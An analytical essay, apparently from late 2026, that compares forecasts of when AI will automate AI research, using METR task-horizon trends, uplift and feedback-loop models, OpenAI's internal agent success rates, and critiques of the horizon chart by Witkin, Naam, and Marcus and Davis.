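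The choice of threshold adds more uncertainty. Lifland's ten working years and Moss's 125 years are 3.6 doublings apart, which would take 13 months at the latest reported pace or 25 months at the long-run pace. A threshold also means little unless the tasks are specified. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects 50% horizons on software tasks that are easy to check to reach years to decades by the end of 2026, but it puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 slightly below 30%.

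Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, accept the criticism. They write that it is unclear which horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one would do. In August they added two other ways to set the requirement, company revenue and coding uplift, which they prefer. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. If uplift minus 1 doubles every D months, then

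months until automated coder = D × log₂((U_needed − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's central values were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or 4.2, doublings and gives a date of May 2028. Raising the requirement to 40 adds only five months, so the threshold matters less than it does with horizons. The estimate of present uplift is a bigger weakness. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks its recruitment of participants biased this downwards. Anthropic's staff reported about 4. Starting from 1.1 instead of 2 moves the date to the autumn of 2029.

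Revenue, uplift and horizons gave similar dates, which the three forecasters found somewhat encouraging. Their own dates for an automated coder, if companies go as fast as they can, still differed a good deal:

| Forecast of August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
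| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The late dates are so far off partly because the forecasters expect compute and staff to grow more slowly in later years. If automation doesn't arrive while both are growing quickly, it could take decades. Kokotajlo had already moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### A model with eight parameters

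The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's has eight and leaves out the task horizon altogether, because METR considers it too poorly defined to show whether doublings get shorter. It consists of two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = s(v × (log(C × S) − log E_half))

S is software efficiency, L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labour and to compute, and β again measures how much harder progress becomes. The function s is the logistic curve, v sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute, and E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks.

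In the model, people work only on tasks AI can't do, so when f, the share of tasks AI can do, is 50%, each remaining task gets twice as many people. Only these human tasks can hold up the work, however few remain, because AI labour is never in short supply. The automated share approaches 100% without reaching it, and the model has no separate role for research taste.

A rough estimate can be made from the middle of METR's ranges, assuming that the share of research tasks AI could do, f, was 37.5% in January 2026 and that every 17-fold increase in effective compute multiplies the odds f/(1 − f) by e. Reaching 99% then takes about two million times as much effective compute. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, and AI reaches 99% in the autumn of 2031. METR's simulations also include slower growth in compute after 2029, diminishing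 returns and the feedback from automation, and their median is 2032.

In METR's model, superhuman AI researchers arrive after 2036 only if automation is slow and returns diminish strongly. METR concludes that any reasonable model will put their arrival before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. This is a bold conclusion, since METR says the work took about 15 hours and used educated guesses for parameters. METR also doubts that anyone can test the model on past data, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

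The later findings at Anthropic are hard to reconcile with these equations. With middle values, α is only about 0.21, so automating 99% of tasks multiplies research output by 100^0.21, or 2.6. To speed up progress 1.7 times, AI would have to multiply human labour 12-fold, which means automating 92% of tasks. Even with the highest α in METR's range, it would have to automate 78%. Yet staff at Anthropic told METR that AI mostly assists them. Either labour contributes more to research than in the model, or AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

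### When the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask what it takes for AI progress to keep accelerating when nothing from outside increases, neither staff nor chips. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. The strength of this loop is a product:

loop strength = return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms

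Each factor is an elasticity. If it is above 1, the growth rate rises over time. If it is 1, growth is exponential, and if it is below 1, the growth rate falls unless outside inputs keep increasing.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They estimate from the relation between training compute and the index that a 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points. For the product of these two effects and the effect of capability on research effort to reach 1, each index point must raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15%.

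They have almost no direct evidence on that last number, so they estimate it from a survey. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI gave engineers little or no clear uplift. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold uplift, and the 16th root of 4 is 1.09, or 9% per point. The table follows a 1% improvement in algorithms around the loop at that value and at a made-up value of 20%:

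| Effort gained per index point | Loop strength | 1st round | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.585 | 1% | 0.59% | 0.34% | 0.20% | 0.12% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 1.3 | 1% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.9% | no limit |

The loop in the upper row dies out, but it still eventually multiplies each outside improvement by 2.4. Progress can therefore be twice as fast as before, as METR estimates for Anthropic, without being self-sustaining.

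The conclusion that the loop is below 1 is fragile. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite one of tenfold a year. Using the tenfold figure and leaving everything else unchanged gives a return to research of 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, below their estimate of 9%. Two other corrections would lower that 9% estimate. They think the fourfold uplift is very likely too high, and it applies only to labour. If labour makes up a third of research effort, 9% per point becomes about 3%. But they also expect the gain per point to be rising, so an average since early 2025 probably understates the current value.

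To remedy this, they ask companies to publish how much they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research, and how much computation each new model took. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI.

### Too few chips for the experiments

A company with a million automated researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs. If experiments limit progress, extra automated researchers would mostly wait for chips to become available.

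The models treat this limit differently. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, more researchers of any kind add nothing. In METR's equations, labour can make up for scarce compute, but with sharply diminishing returns. In the AI Futures Model, labour and compute are slightly harder to substitute for each other, so even unlimited compute could not produce unlimited progress. METR replies that this difference hardly matters, because the ratio of labour to compute changes only 10- to 100-fold over the years in question. An attempt to estimate from company data how well one can replace the other was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute, or at least asking managers how much each would help.

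A bottleneck can also appear in the algorithms. Suppose training has two steps that each use one unit of compute, and AI reduces the compute needed for only one of them. A tenfold reduction in that step lowers the total from 2 units to 1.1, which makes training 1.8 times as efficient. Further reductions in the same step can't make training more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts like this, in which the loop is briefly stronger than 1 and then weakens. They also think that AI progress may speed up on research tasks that a program can check, but not on most other work.

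The best evidence that no such limit is near comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic. As thezvi quotes it, METR found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute for training and experiments that would stop further progress within 12 months. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more details, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

### AI 2027's pace and the November forecasts

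In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), AI takes over coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. When they published, the writers considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's numbers with events and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update gave 70–90%.

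These percentages are averages of very different measures. Second Thoughts objected that, by the forecasters' own estimate, AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what they had predicted, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65%. One of the forecasters replied that company revenue, which was at 80% of the prediction in the February grading, had since exceeded the prediction.

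Uplift had lagged furthest behind the AI 2027 scenario, but after METR's report on Anthropic it was ahead. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, calculate from the report that AI is speeding up progress 1.7 times, a pace that AI 2027 reaches about five months later. AI's contribution may really have grown that quickly, but forecasters also measure uplift worse than any of the other quantities.

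Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Model had given a less than 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. The group's forecasters now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. With such a system, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

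| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of research that Claude does at Anthropic | late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

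Much of the data comes from one company over about a year, which weakens the agreement as evidence. The earliest date is the least convincing because it comes from the few simulations in which AI had already sped up research by 1.7 times, and those tend to have unusual parameters. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted dates moved later. They describe their analysis of why the model failed as highly preliminary.

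The trend in uplift per index point addresses a gap in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, which averages the gain over 16 points. If each point now adds more than the last, the loop could pass the threshold soon even though the average lies well below it. But that conclusion relies on extrapolating a change in a rate that nobody has measured directly.

Some readers of the same evidence are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam rejects the curves because horizons on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 implied.

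## Whether the horizon trend carries over to real work

Company records can conflict with METR's chart because METR's test tasks differ from ordinary work. In the original suite, every task is self-contained and scored by a program. At work, as Lee points out, a task often depends on other tasks and other people, and sometimes nobody is sure what needs doing. The goal can change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the finished job is any good.

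METR acknowledged this when it introduced the measure in 2025. Witkin quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real work. Besides being scored automatically, the tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and few of them limit the agent's resources. A single mistake rarely ruins the result, and little in the environment changes unless the agent changes it. In the post announcing the results, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR added that agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as a remote executive assistant's.

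### A lower line or a flatter one

Suppose an agent's horizon on real work is shorter than its horizon on test tasks by a factor g. If g stays the same as agents improve, the line for real work runs below METR's line with the same slope, and every forecast date moves later by

delay = D × log₂(g)

With g = 10 and a doubling time D of 3.6 months, the delay is 12 months. But if horizons on real work double only every seven months, g would grow from 10 to about 94 in two years, and the delay would keep getting longer.

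Kwa and colleagues tested in their first data whether messiness lowers agents' success rates and whether it slows their improvement. They scored their longer tasks for messiness from 0 to 16, with one point for each feature such as a novel situation, a limited resource or a need for real-time coordination. Each extra point lowered an agent's success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to the rate predicted from the task's length. Yet success rates rose at similar speeds on the messier and the tidier tasks. This suggests that messiness lowers the trend line without changing its slope, but the tasks covered only a narrow range of messiness. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while METR thinks writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

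Human review also shortens the horizon. According to *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half of the solutions that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs, because of poor code quality or broken conventions. If maintainers rejected half of the passing solutions at every task length, an agent would have to pass the tests every time for them to accept half its work, so no agent could have a 50% horizon by their standard. The task length at which they accepted a quarter of its work would equal its ordinary 50% horizon and grow just as fast. Growth would differ only if the share of passing solutions they rejected changed as agents improved.

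### Horizons in other fields

In 2025 METR also estimated horizons from benchmarks outside its own suite. On science questions, mathematics competitions and programming contests, the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. So METR's software tasks were not unusual, at least among tests of reasoning and code.

On computer-use tasks, where an agent operates websites and ordinary programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, that gap amounts to a delay of 21 to 27 months. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

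These results support the view that task horizons grow at a common rate across many kinds of computer task, though from very different starting points. They are weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because nearly all the data again came from benchmarks with clear right answers. Many of the human times were also rough estimates.

### OpenAI's record of its own agents

OpenAI has better data on real work because its researchers give coding agents thousands of dollars' worth of such work every day. It published initial results in September 2026 and fuller ones on 18 November in *Research acceleration*. Between March and October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

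The hours are estimates of how long the work would take a person, whereas METR times people on many of its tasks. The success rates are also estimates, and they refer to work that the agent completed on its own. That condition matters because more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data had needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

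Success varies greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from its report, as given in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single types of task, so they may overlap.

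| Kind of work | Estimated success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

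Coding for inference comes last, which is odd because agents are supposed to do best where a program can check the result, and one can test whether such code works and how fast it runs. Perhaps the code belongs to large systems that take a long time to learn. Differences in job length may also explain part of the spread, if monitoring jobs are mostly short and coding jobs mostly long.

The results for the two task lengths can be roughly compared with METR's growth rate. In March the agents succeeded on 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they succeeded on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. So the task length at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

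METR's formula for the success curve turns the same four percentages into horizons. Placing each group of tasks at its geometric midpoint, 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives:

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March | October | Growth | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |

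At one doubling every 3.6 months, both horizons would have grown almost fourfold. The 50% horizon grew more slowly than that, but faster than METR's long-run trend of one doubling every seven months. The 80% horizon hardly grew at all, because the curve became shallower. However, the 80% values are extrapolated to tasks ten times shorter than any in the calculation, and they are very sensitive to the measured success rates. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would have changed by only eight minutes.

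### Naam's 16 minutes and nine minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's internal tasks, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and at about nine minutes for Google's. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released its model Gemini Argon, but the chart covers only one period.

For comparison, Naam estimates the 80% horizon on METR's tasks using a rule of thumb that it doubles with every five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. His estimates are roughly nine hours, which is 33 times the horizon at OpenAI, and six hours, which is 41 times the horizon at Google. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or a year and a half at the latest reported pace. Because the horizon at OpenAI grew so slowly from June to October, he concludes that the gap is widening.

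His adjustment allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks that researchers gave agents, and for faults in the agents' tools. Some such correction is necessary, because a few impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.66 in METR's formula, close to the October value for OpenAI, has an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. If 10% of its tasks are impossible, it has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its measured 80% horizon then drops to five minutes, while its 50% horizon drops only from 120 minutes to 86. If more than 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon.

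The right adjustment depends on how many tasks were impossible, which is hard to establish afterwards. Naam says this uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions. But he describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the adjustment may account for some of the difference between 33 and 41. His figure of 16 minutes matches the value calculated from the two groups of tasks partly by luck, because that calculation includes no adjustment.

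A second correction is that METR's human times come from skilled contractors who are new to the project. Contractors took much longer to fix problems in METR's own software than the staff who maintained it. Agents did about as well on these problems as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the staff's times predicted. Naam acknowledges the difference between contractors' and staff's times and puts it at up to tenfold.

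If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the code, a task that takes them 16 minutes could take a METR contractor 160 minutes. The 33-fold gap would then shrink to about threefold, and Google's 41-fold gap to about fourfold. The remaining gap would delay forecasts by six or seven months. This is the most favourable case for the benchmark, because a tenfold difference is the upper end of the range. If the estimates already refer to an outsider, no correction is needed. METR's 80% horizons are also uncertain by about a factor of two, and the ones used here come from index scores instead of direct tests.

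According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026), OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. Researchers may have learned what agents do badly and stopped delegating it, which would make the growth rate look too high, but they may equally have started delegating more ambitious tasks, which would make it look too low.

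Suppose half of an agent's tasks are monitoring jobs, where it succeeds 79% of the time, and half involve inference code, where it succeeds 25% of the time. Its overall success rate is 52%. Later it improves by 10 percentage points at both, but researchers now trust it with more code, so monitoring makes up only a quarter of its tasks. Its overall success rate falls to 48.5%.

Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers gave their agents more complex and longer-running tasks between January and August. Sorting tasks by length controls for the increase in length but not in complexity. The slow growth in the 80% horizon may therefore understate the agents' progress, but determining by how much would require results for a fixed mix of tasks.

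Agents with a short 80% horizon can still be useful. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, at list prices. In an internal poll that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Researchers can check the work and ask again, but this takes time, and TechRadar notes that tasks that look finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

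### Tasks that call for judgment

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that a program can't easily score. Newsroom America describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR chose such tasks because AI research requires judgment as well as code, for instance to decide which question is worth studying.

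The first result is striking because these models have horizons of about a working week on software tasks, and designing a test is ordinary work for METR's researchers. But it is hard to build a trend on zero useful designs, because the models could improve considerably before their first design passed. It would also help to know how many designs by human newcomers the same staff would find useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who commented on the update, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the results, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

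Epoch AI got a similar result when it tested six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's capability index.

These measurements are from one date, and there is very little evidence on how fast judgment is improving. Some of it comes from OpenAI's interviews with its researchers. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, they credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, the pretraining researchers said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited it with key insights, and another said their own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with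 every idea they named. This is a small change in the recollections of a few people, but it concerns the area where METR found the models weakest.

### Witkin's objections

In Transformer, the writer Nathan Witkin argues that METR's chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He thinks the headline should be the results on the messier half of the tasks, where no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time.

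This is a fair complaint about how people used the chart, but the figure is from early 2025, when the leading horizon was about an hour. The messier tasks may also have been longer, so the low success rate may partly reflect their length. The same METR paper found similar growth on the messier tasks. This supports the trend's growth rate, though the horizon lengths still overstate what models can do on messier work.

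Witkin also suspects that models had seen many of the answers. He could identify 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from HCAST, its collection of longer tasks. Eleven of these contained tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. METR's later check gives him limited support, because leaving out the public tasks made a large difference only to Claude Opus 4.6.

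His most serious charge concerns the human times. METR recruited most of the testers through its employees' professional networks, and by his count it had around three successful attempts per task. It also paid by the hour, so someone who worked slowly earned more. METR did offer two bonuses, one for success and one for being the fastest. At $75 an hour, on a task that takes people four hours on average, the bonuses work out like this:

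| Tester | Hourly pay | Success bonus | Bonus for fastest time | Total | Per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes in 6 hours | $450 | $150 | | $600 | $100 |
| Finishes in 4 hours | $300 | $150 | | $450 | $112 |
| Finishes first, in 3 hours | $225 | $150 | $300 | $675 | $225 |

Witkin has a point, because testers who doubt they will be fastest can earn more in total by taking longer. But anyone with other paid work is still better off finishing quickly. Like other errors in the human times, slow working would distort the growth rate only if people slowed down more on long tasks than on short ones, which would make growth look faster than it is.

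The small sample is a good reason to distrust any single horizon estimate. The doubling time is more reliable, since it hardly changed when ErnestScribbler accounted for the small number of attempts.

### Marcus and Davis on the vertical axis

In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praise METR's tasks but reject the chart. They argue that time is an arbitrary measure of difficulty. How long people take to count the words in a passage depends mostly on its length, and how long they take to answer a question depends on what they already know. Marcus and Davis think one could assemble a reasonable set of such tasks on which GPT-4's horizon would be 30 seconds, and another on which it would be 20 minutes. METR's estimate of four minutes would then depend on which tasks it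 happened to include.

They are right about the level of the horizon, which differed by a factor of up to 100 between fields in METR's own comparison. METR also acknowledges in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even the growth rate depends somewhat on the choice of tasks, and adds that revising the suite showed how important it is to define which tasks a horizon refers to.

Marcus and Davis go further and say that nobody can use the chart to make meaningful predictions. For tasks like METR's, that was too pessimistic. The trend Kwa and colleagues had fitted by early 2025 would have taken the leading horizon from one hour to about three and a half hours by February 2026. Progress was faster than that. METR measured 12 hours, and even the low end of its margin of error was above the forecast. Marcus and Davis have a stronger objection to applying the line to all intellectual work. They note that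 METR's technical paper did not do this, and they blame posts on social media, including METR's own.

Marcus returned to the subject in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* in May 2026, when METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. He objected that a 50% success rate is not evidence of reliability, and that METR's suite would still be hard enough if the required success rate were 80% or 95%. METR does publish 80% horizons, and estimated Mythos's at about four hours, but its suite is too small to measure a 99% horizon.

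The success rate an agent needs depends on the consequences of failure. A company that sends an agent's work straight to customers needs a rate close to 99%. A researcher who can easily check ten attempts needs only one to succeed. Lewis notes that, for a scientific breakthrough, any success rate above zero would be transformative.

Marcus also suggests why the growth in horizons might not carry over. He attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and programs that verify results, which help most in coding and mathematics. If he is right, horizons in other fields would grow more slowly as well as start lower. Epoch AI's findings partly support him. The three measures on which it found faster progress since 2023 are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. METR's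 finding of similar growth in computer use is evidence against his view, but it dates from 2025, before most of the gains Marcus is writing about.
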